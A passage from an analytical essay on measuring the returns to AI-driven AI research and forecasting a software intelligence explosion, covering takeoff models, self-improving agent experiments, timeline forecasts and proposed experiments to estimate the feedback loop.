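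But this applies only to research that agents do alone. Inside a company, their work is one input among several, so making it 2.6 times as productive raises total research effort by much less. Still, the experiment measures the calibration's least certain number more directly than a survey does, because it records what the models accomplished.

### From one part to the whole

Agents usually improve one part of an AI system, but a takeoff model needs the effect on the whole system. For example, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, an agent announced in 2025, uses Gemini models to rewrite code and scores the results with automated tests. It made a kernel used in training Gemini 23 percent faster, which reduced Gemini's training time by 1 percent.

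The kernel's speed rose by 0.30 doublings and the speed of the whole training run by 0.015. The overall gain was a twentieth as large because the kernel accounted for only about 5 percent of training time. Even reducing the kernel's running time to zero would have cut training time by at most about 5 percent.

Cunningham and colleagues multiply the strength of the loop by this fraction when AI improves only one component. If an experiment on the kernel gave an r of 1.2, the corresponding return for training as a whole would be about 0.06. The fraction also shrinks as the component improves, so a burst of progress can be temporary. If agents improved every component at the same rate, the fractions would add up to one and the loop would keep its full strength. An experiment on a single kernel can't show whether agents can do that.

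The NanoGPT speedrun avoids part of this problem, because it times a complete training run. But it does so for a small model, and Cunningham and colleagues warn that many improvements in training pay off mainly at large scale. They give an extreme example:

capability = min(A, T) × T

Here T is training compute. Once A exceeds T, the capability response is zero until the developer gets more compute, so the loop stops no matter how high r is. This matters more for takeoff than it did for past progress, because compute kept growing in the past, while a software intelligence explosion is supposed to happen on fixed hardware. Companies may also have found mostly improvements for large models because they expected to keep building larger ones. If so, they might look for a different kind of improvement once compute stopped growing.

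### Narrow and broad capabilities

The ECI measures capability as one number, but the feedback loop requires only the skills that improve AI software. Cunningham and colleagues call these skills narrow capabilities and distinguish them from the broad capabilities that matter for the wider economy. AI could become extremely good at optimizing training code, where a test shows whether each change works, but remain mediocre at tasks that are harder to check. Software progress would then accelerate without a matching effect on the economy.

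For broad capabilities to accelerate too, software gains must keep improving them enough. Suppose software's growth rate rises by 0.1 percent for every 1 percent improvement in software. If the effect of software on broad capabilities weakens by 0.2 percent over the same 1 percent, growth in broad capabilities slows by 0.1 percent. Cunningham and colleagues guess that this weakening is close to zero, since the ECI has risen steadily with the logarithm of compute over many orders of magnitude. Their evidence comes from benchmarks, which mostly measure tasks with clear answers.

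A narrow test such as the speedrun is more useful for takeoff modeling than it may seem, because an agent doesn't need to give good legal advice to speed up AI research. A takeoff model can use a result from training code even if the agent is poor at everything else. But that result can't be used to forecast how AI will change the economy.

However, AI research itself may require broad capabilities. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that agents could make steady gains on benchmarks and still fail to find the breakthroughs that would let models learn efficiently in new environments. The loop would then accelerate only one kind of software progress. But an agent trying to raise a benchmark score might also happen to find an algorithm that learns from far less data, which would help with almost everything.

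### Two conditions instead of one

In a model from October 2026, Tadepalli objects to measuring research effort as a single quantity. Doing so assumes that enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Some number of first-year computer science students could then do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models, and enough copies of a weak AI could replace a strong one.

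Tadepalli therefore divides research into tasks and separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do. Efficiency is how much research a given amount of computing power produces on those tasks. Each has its own returns:

efficiency returns = growth rate of efficiency / growth rate of research input

capability returns = rate at which the human share of tasks shrinks / ((1 − σ) × growth rate of research input)

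Here σ measures how easily more work on one task makes up for less work on another. It lies between zero and one, so too little work on one task limits how much more work on the others can add.

A software intelligence explosion requires the returns for both efficiency and capability to exceed one. If only efficiency improves fast enough, the tasks that still need people eventually limit progress. If only capability improves fast enough, AI can take on more tasks, but the same computing power has to cover all of them.

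| | Estimate | 95% interval | Share of simulations above one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Both | | | 49% |

The simulations draw each input at random from a range based on published evidence. Tadepalli warns that 49 percent is not the probability of an explosion, and that the data are too noisy to support a precise probability. A more robust result is that efficiency returns are the lower of the two in 80 percent of simulations.

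Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while learning all the other inputs together would remove only 24 percent. An explosion occurs in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, and in 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest.

The efficiency estimate combines four sources. In the table, the growth rates are in logarithmic units per year, and research input grows at 0.86.

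| Evidence | Growth rate | Weight | Efficiency returns from this source alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of running open models at a fixed score | 1.17 | 1/2 | 1.36 |
| Compute to train language models | 0.99 | 1/6 | 1.15 |
| Compute to train image recognition models | 0.92 | 1/6 | 1.07 |
| Training improvements that don't depend on scale | 0.09 | 1/6 | 0.10 |

Three of the four sources give efficiency returns above one, and the fourth gives returns far below one. The combined estimate of 1.07 is close to one largely because Tadepalli gives so much weight to that single low number. Without it, the combined estimate would be 1.26. Counting experiment compute as a research input would reduce the 1.07 to 0.80.

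Capability returns look safer but depend on more assumptions. METR's time horizon for frontier models has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46 percent of that growth to software. Tadepalli estimates how much more research longer horizons would automate by fitting a curve to the distribution of human working time across tasks of different lengths. By this curve, each doubling of the horizon automates 60 percent of the work that still needs people.

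That 60 percent comes from only 15 tasks longer than four hours. Fitting the curve to all tasks longer than one hour reduces capability returns from 3.45 to about 1.4. If σ were also zero, so that extra work on one task could not make up for any shortfall on another, capability returns would be about 0.5. The median across the simulations, 2.01, is a better central figure than 3.45 because the ranges for several inputs extend mostly toward lower returns.

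### Where a better scaffold belongs

A scaffold gain on a frozen model could count toward either condition. Eth and Davidson at Forethought count better performance on a task AI can already attempt as a capability improvement. Tadepalli counts it as an efficiency improvement, because Tadepalli treats doing a task better as equivalent to doing it more cheaply and counts only the ability to do new tasks as capability.

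By this definition, the Darwin Gödel Machine's rise from 20 to 50 percent on SWE-bench is a mixture, because the starting agent could probably solve some of the newly solved tasks occasionally, while others were probably out of its reach. The benchmark score doesn't separate the two groups. Running each agent many times on every task would help, since a task that the starting agent never solves in many attempts is more likely to have been out of its reach.

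Treating the whole gain as capability gives an implausible result. The gain corresponds to about 2.3 doublings of the time horizon, which by Tadepalli's curve would automate 88 percent of the remaining human work in AI research. Better tools for viewing and editing files did not automate anywhere near that much. METR measures time horizons using models that already have reasonable scaffolds. The run only caught up with those scaffolds, so it added almost no capability at the frontier.

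The Red Queen Gödel Machine nearly matched high-effort performance at low effort, a result that fits the efficiency condition better. If its final agent also used less compute per task, the same computing power could do more of that work. Gains in the speedrun are only indirect evidence about efficiency in Tadepalli's sense, because they reduce the compute needed to train models, not to run them.

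In Tadepalli's model, the lower of the two returns determines whether progress eventually accelerates. If efficiency has the lower return, as in most of the simulations, even a very high r for scaffold gains that add new tasks would not change the forecast. An experiment that recorded the cost of reaching a fixed score would be more useful.

### A forecast from one company's speed-up

The most prominent recent forecast does not use a measured r. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, bases it mainly on METR's assessment that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimate from this that AI has made progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Even in their most aggressive earlier forecast, the chance of reaching that level by November 2026 was less than 4 percent.

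In the first stage of their model, AI automates coding. In the second, it automates research taste, which is the judgment needed to choose good experiments. The third is a possible intelligence explosion. Whether progress accelerates in that stage depends on whether AI's research taste improves fast enough to make up for ideas getting harder to find. This is much the same comparison expressed by r, though the model uses separate parameters for the two sides.

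Measurements of agents enter the model mainly in the first stage. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) uses METR's time horizons, how much AI speeds up software engineers, and AI companies' revenue to estimate how much training compute, adjusted for better software, AI needs to automate coding. These measurements help to determine when automation arrives. They don't show how quickly returns to research effort diminish afterward, which a result from self-improving agents would help to estimate.

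For the November update, Lifland and colleagues kept their existing parameter ranges and selected the simulations that matched the 1.7-fold speed-up. They compared the result with several simpler extrapolations. The table gives their dates for the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher, roughly the point when a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.

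| Method | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Simulations that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 (median) |
| Extrapolation of research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extrapolation of the productivity gain per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Extrapolation of Anthropic's automation levels | late 2027 |
| Extrapolation of self-reported productivity | mid-2028 |

The methods agree fairly well, but they are not independent, since most of them extend recent trends at Anthropic or rely on reports from its staff. Lorica points out that much of METR's evidence involves tasks with clear answers, and METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. An additional toy model predicts superintelligence in about a year, but only by assuming that software alone can sustain the acceleration, which an estimate of r is supposed to test.

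Selecting simulations by their current speed also does little to constrain r directly, since a 1.7-fold speed-up can occur whether r is above or below one. The selected simulations reach that speed-up mostly through better research taste, which in the median case already equals that of a typical human researcher.

How fast the speed-up grows is more informative. In one version, Lifland and colleagues also require a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, and the forecasts become slower. These two figures can be put into Cunningham and colleagues' condition. An observed speed-up combines λ and the research response, so neither has to be measured separately, and the condition becomes:

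rise in the speed of progress per ECI point × 6.5 > β

The speed-up rose from 1.2 to 1.7, an increase of 0.35 in logarithmic units. Suppose Anthropic's models gained six ECI points in those six months, roughly the average pace between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8. The left side is then about 0.38, so progress would sustain its own acceleration only if β were below 0.38. If the speed-up refers to all AI progress, nearly half of which comes from software, then software must have sped up more than 1.7-fold, and the limit rises to about 0.6. The limit would be lower if the models gained more than six points, and higher if each new point now helps more than the last.

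The estimates of β for computer chess (0.48) and the speedrun (near zero, but very uncertain) don't settle its value. An agent experiment could help estimate β, even without a complete estimate of r, by measuring how quickly a frozen model's progress slows. But its progress also slows when it runs out of improvements it can find, and mistaking that for ideas getting harder to find would make the estimate of β too high.

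## Experiments that would give a usable estimate

No single experiment with agents would give a reliable r, but several could each measure one part of the feedback loop. Most ideas in the table come from the literature, and the last column marks the additions inferred from it.

| Experiment | What varies | What stays fixed | What it estimates | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successive models on one problem | The language model | Starting code, scaffold, budget | How research ability rises with capability | Published; the private test problem is an inference |
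| Fixed and evolving improvers | The improver and the budget | Language model, starting agent, tasks | Feedback through better scaffolds | Published tests; the calculation of r is an inference |
| Labor and compute | AI labor and experiment compute, separately | Language model, problem | How easily one replaces the other | Published proposal; the cost estimates are inferences |
| Small and large training runs | Size of the trained model | The change under test | How much of a gain survives at larger scale | Published proposal; testing rejected changes is an inference |

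### Choosing the problem

METR lists eight criteria for a good test. The problem should resemble frontier AI research, with one clear measure of success and results that are easy to verify. Progress on it should be regular, because occasional breakthroughs after months of failure make it hard to estimate what additional spending achieves. Data should exist on what people have spent on the problem and what they gained. The starting code should contain little work by other agents. The agent should not know about later improvements, and its developer should not have trained it on the problem.

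The last three criteria are hard to meet with a public contest. Recent code includes work by agents, and newer models may remember later improvements to older code. The NanoGPT speedrun has both problems, and METR doesn't know whether OpenAI and Anthropic train their models on it.

A private problem would avoid this conflict. An experimenter could pay people to work on it without AI, record their hours and keep their improvements secret. The companies running the tested models would also have to agree not to train on the logs. At the speedrun's later price of $2,500 per percent, cutting training time by 20 percent would cost about $56,000.

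### Successive models from one starting point

METR and Prime Intellect have each run several models starting from the same code. Repeating this on a private problem would give a cleaner estimate of the research response, which is how much research effort rises with AI capability.

The precision of the estimate depends on the number of runs. Suppose repeated runs of the same model vary by about 30 percent, and the experiment compares two models that are six ECI points apart. With one run per model, the standard error of the research response is about 0.07, nearly half the threshold of 0.15 in the calibration by Cunningham and colleagues. With ten runs per model, the standard error falls to about 0.02.

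The experiment should also test each model at several budgets. If the newer model keeps its lead at larger budgets, that would suggest it can find improvements that the older one can't, and isn't just searching faster.

This experiment would not show how much earlier models had contributed to the newer one, and it leaves out people working with AI. METR thinks a comparison of people with and without AI would be very informative but difficult to organize. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes comparing people, agents and mixed teams on the same tasks. Recruiting experts makes this expensive, but adding agents costs little where a human baseline already exists.

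For Tadepalli's model, the experiment would have to measure efficiency and capability separately, which a single score for agents working alone can't do.

### Fixed and evolving improvers

The Darwin Gödel Machine's comparison with a fixed improver used only one run length, and the two versions cost different amounts. A better experiment would give both versions equal budgets of, for example, $5,000, $10,000, $20,000 and $40,000, with repeated runs at each level. *RSIGym* (2026) describes a suitable environment, in which the experimenter can change the total budget while keeping the rest of the setup fixed. The system charges the agent for each operation, shows its balance and stops everything when the money runs out.

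Even at equal budgets, this comparison doesn't show that later improvers are better than earlier ones, because the two soon work on different agents, some of which are easier to improve (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026, *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*). In the paper's example, any improver gains 0.1 from one starting agent and 0.8 from another. A later improver that works on the second agent therefore looks much better than an equally good early improver that works on the first.

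In a swap test, an earlier and a later improver each start from the same agent with the same budget, and the experimenter scores the results on separate tasks. Of 26 studies that claimed to have produced a better improver, only four ran this test with matched budgets. In one of them, on a system called MetaRSI, the updated improver added 7.2 points and the original added 4.9.

Chen and colleagues do not use the swap test to calculate r, but the law of motion makes this possible. Both improvers face equally difficult problems at the start, so β cancels out when comparing their speeds. Suppose the later improver has twice the software level and makes progress 1.5 times as fast. If doubling the software level also doubles research ability, then:

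λ = log₂(1.5) = 0.58

The fixed improver's results at different budgets can then provide β. If each doubling of a large budget adds 0.8 doublings of software, 1/β is 0.8, and:

r = λ × (1/β) = 0.58 × 0.8 = 0.47

If doubling the software level does not exactly double research ability, the experiment estimates the strength of the whole feedback loop instead of r. That estimate is still useful for a takeoff model, although it covers only feedback through scaffolds.

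The estimate of β is the weak point. With a small budget, the result depends on the unknown starting stock, while with a large one it may reflect the agent's limits instead of the difficulty of finding ideas. *ResearchGym* (2026) reports that agents' gains typically leveled off after about nine hours, and that much of the later effort went into retries and debugging. Records of people working on the same problem might give a better estimate of β.

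Noise is the other difficulty. Srikanth and colleagues ran a swap test with AIDE², giving a discovered agent and Weco's own agent three runs of 50 steps each. The average final grades were 0.780 for the discovered agent and 0.782 for Weco's. The discovered agent got close to its final grade after about 20 steps, compared with 40 for Weco's, but three runs are too few to establish a difference.

With three runs on each side, a standard test has an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is about three times the normal spread between runs. Detecting a difference equal to that spread takes about 17 runs on each side. At the Darwin Gödel Machine's price of $22,000 per run, those 34 or so runs would cost about $750,000. Testing whether improvements compound would require further swap tests with successive improvers.

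The experiment also needs a control group in which no change can help. Chen and colleagues calculate that a run testing 99 useless changes would still accept about four of them on average, if the measurement errors are independent. AIDE² accepted only seven changes in its main run. Its results on other benchmarks suggest that these were not all luck, but the number of accepted changes is weak evidence of progress.

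### AI labor and experiment compute

Ho and Whitfill have proposed randomizing research inputs, as have Cunningham and colleagues. *Athanor* (2026) gives an idea of the cost. It describes a four-day campaign in which agents researched how to improve language models after their initial training. The campaign cost about $11,800. Only 9 percent of that went on running the agents, so doubling their labor would add about $1,100, while doubling the GPU time would add about $10,800.

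Using ten times the labor and a tenth of the GPU time would raise the ratio of labor to GPU time a hundredfold for about the same total cost. The experiment would need runs at several ratios, plus some with both inputs doubled to measure the returns to research as a whole.

Compute seems to have been the scarcer input in this campaign. The agents spent 87 percent of their time waiting for jobs, while the GPUs were idle and waiting for an agent less than 1 percent of the time. More agents might have helped very little unless they had better ideas about what to run.

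Agents can also waste compute. *ComputeWise* (Pakhomov, Pakhomova et al., 2026) found that agents without help used only 52 percent of their GPU time for work needed for the answer. Another 22 percent went to unnecessary work, and the GPUs were idle for the rest. If agents waste less when they have less compute, compute will look less important than it is. Experimenters should therefore reduce avoidable waste before varying the inputs.

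A survey would be cheaper still. Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with twice as much of both. The answers would give some indication of how well labor and compute substitute for each other. Suppose a manager expects progress to be 1.2 times as fast with twice the researchers and 1.3 times as fast with twice the compute. If the manager expects doubling both to make progress more than 1.56 times as fast (1.2 × 1.3), labor and compute are complements, and if less, they are good substitutes.

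Such a survey could help decide between the two models in Whitfill and Wu. If labor and compute have equal weight, doubling just one of them brings almost half the gain of doubling both under the model based on total compute, but almost none of it under the model based on frontier-sized experiments. Managers may well be able to tell these cases apart, though their answers would be guesses about situations they haven't experienced.

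### From small models to large ones

An improvement found on a small model can become more or less valuable on a large one. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) explains that some innovations look modest at small scale, so researchers can't easily recognize them before spending a lot on compute. Chan and colleagues cite its finding that transformers, the design behind current language models, were 6.3 times as efficient as older LSTMs in small training runs and 26 times as efficient in runs with 30 times the compute. These gains are 2.7 and 4.7 doublings, so an r calculated from the small runs would be about 40 percent lower than one calculated from the larger runs.

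To measure what share of the gain from agents' changes to a small model carries over to larger ones, an experimenter could train larger models with and without each change. The experimenter would need to retune the settings at every size, since a good change can fail because of a learning rate chosen for a smaller model.

The experiment should also include a random sample of changes that the agents rejected. Otherwise, it would detect improvements that stop working at larger scale but miss changes that work only at that scale.

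Moderately large tests are affordable. One training run in the speedrun costs about 70 cents at Athanor's GPU price. If training data grow in proportion to model size, a model 100 times as large, with 12 billion parameters, needs about 10,000 times the compute, or about $7,000 per run. Testing 20 changes once each at that size would cost about $140,000. Frontier models are still much larger, and only a few companies could run the tests at frontier scale.

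Ho and Whitfill also want to know how much software progress comes from better data. One way to find out would be to train models with an old and a new algorithm, using each algorithm on both old and new data. If data explained most of the progress, they would consider a software intelligence explosion less likely.

### Data from AI companies

Agent experiments can't show how a whole company's research responds to better AI. Cunningham and colleagues therefore ask companies to publish more data. The largest gaps are in data on how fast software efficiency grows inside companies, how research spending is divided among inputs, and how much AI contributes, for example as a share of technical advances. They also ask for staff numbers by seniority, with researchers separate from engineers, and the training compute of models released since 2024.

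Total research spending would be useful too, but only with a price index, because computing power gets cheaper while wages don't. Suppose both spending and software efficiency triple every year. If prices are constant, r is 1. If the price of research inputs falls by 20 percent a year, the real input grows 3.75-fold each year and r is 0.83.

A randomized trial could also measure how much extra AI capability helps researchers. For example, a company could randomly give some teams a newer model than others. This would measure the effect on research under normal working conditions, which experiments with agents working alone can't do.

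Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures of AI research automation and its effects, several of which would fill these gaps. They include how companies divide their compute among research activities, what share of research spending goes to compute, and how many researchers they employ, excluding product and business staff. Software could also track how researchers divide their time between doing research and directing or checking AI, though it would miss thinking done away from the computer. The number of researchers could also mislead, since automating some tasks can make the remaining human work more valuable and lead companies to hire more people.

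Some of these figures are commercially sensitive. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies report them confidentially to governments, possibly as totals for the whole industry. Outsiders can already estimate staff numbers and the distribution of compute from public sources, though less accurately.

### Would the experiments address the real obstacles?

Ho and Whitfill recommend experiments but do not expect them to settle the debate. The results could still go into a flawed model, and few organizations can run tests at frontier scale.

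One reader objected online that existing machine learning research probably already covers the data these experiments would collect. The reader would rather directly study the obstacles to automating research, such as how much data AI needs to learn something and whether it can keep learning on the job.

The literature seems to lack the necessary comparisons. Swap tests are scarce, and Chen and colleagues found that only 20 of 90 studies of recursive self-improvement evaluated two or more complete runs on anything beyond the development tasks. Many more experiments of the usual kind would not make up for this.

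Cost is a more serious objection for small research groups. Srikanth and colleagues say a definitive version of their swap test would be prohibitively expensive, but a large AI company can easily afford a few hundred thousand dollars, or even a few million. Some preliminary work can be much cheaper. Pakhomov and colleagues ran hundreds of experiments on a simulated GPU that replays recorded runs. This works for studying how agents use compute, but a replay presumably can't show whether a new idea would succeed.

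The reader's point about the obstacles to automation is stronger, because those obstacles largely determine when AI can take over research. A forecast therefore needs evidence on them as well as on r. METR also acknowledges that much of AI research has no single score to optimize. An agent could do well in every experiment in the table without being able to choose a promising research direction.

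Experiments can test some of this judgment. *TasteVal* (2026) compares AI systems with human experts. One agent decides which experiments to run and interprets the results, while a separate agent writes and runs the code. The first agent has to choose its experiments carefully because the limit is 40 GPU-hours over at most five days. But someone else selects the task, and the agent's goal is to get the best score on it.
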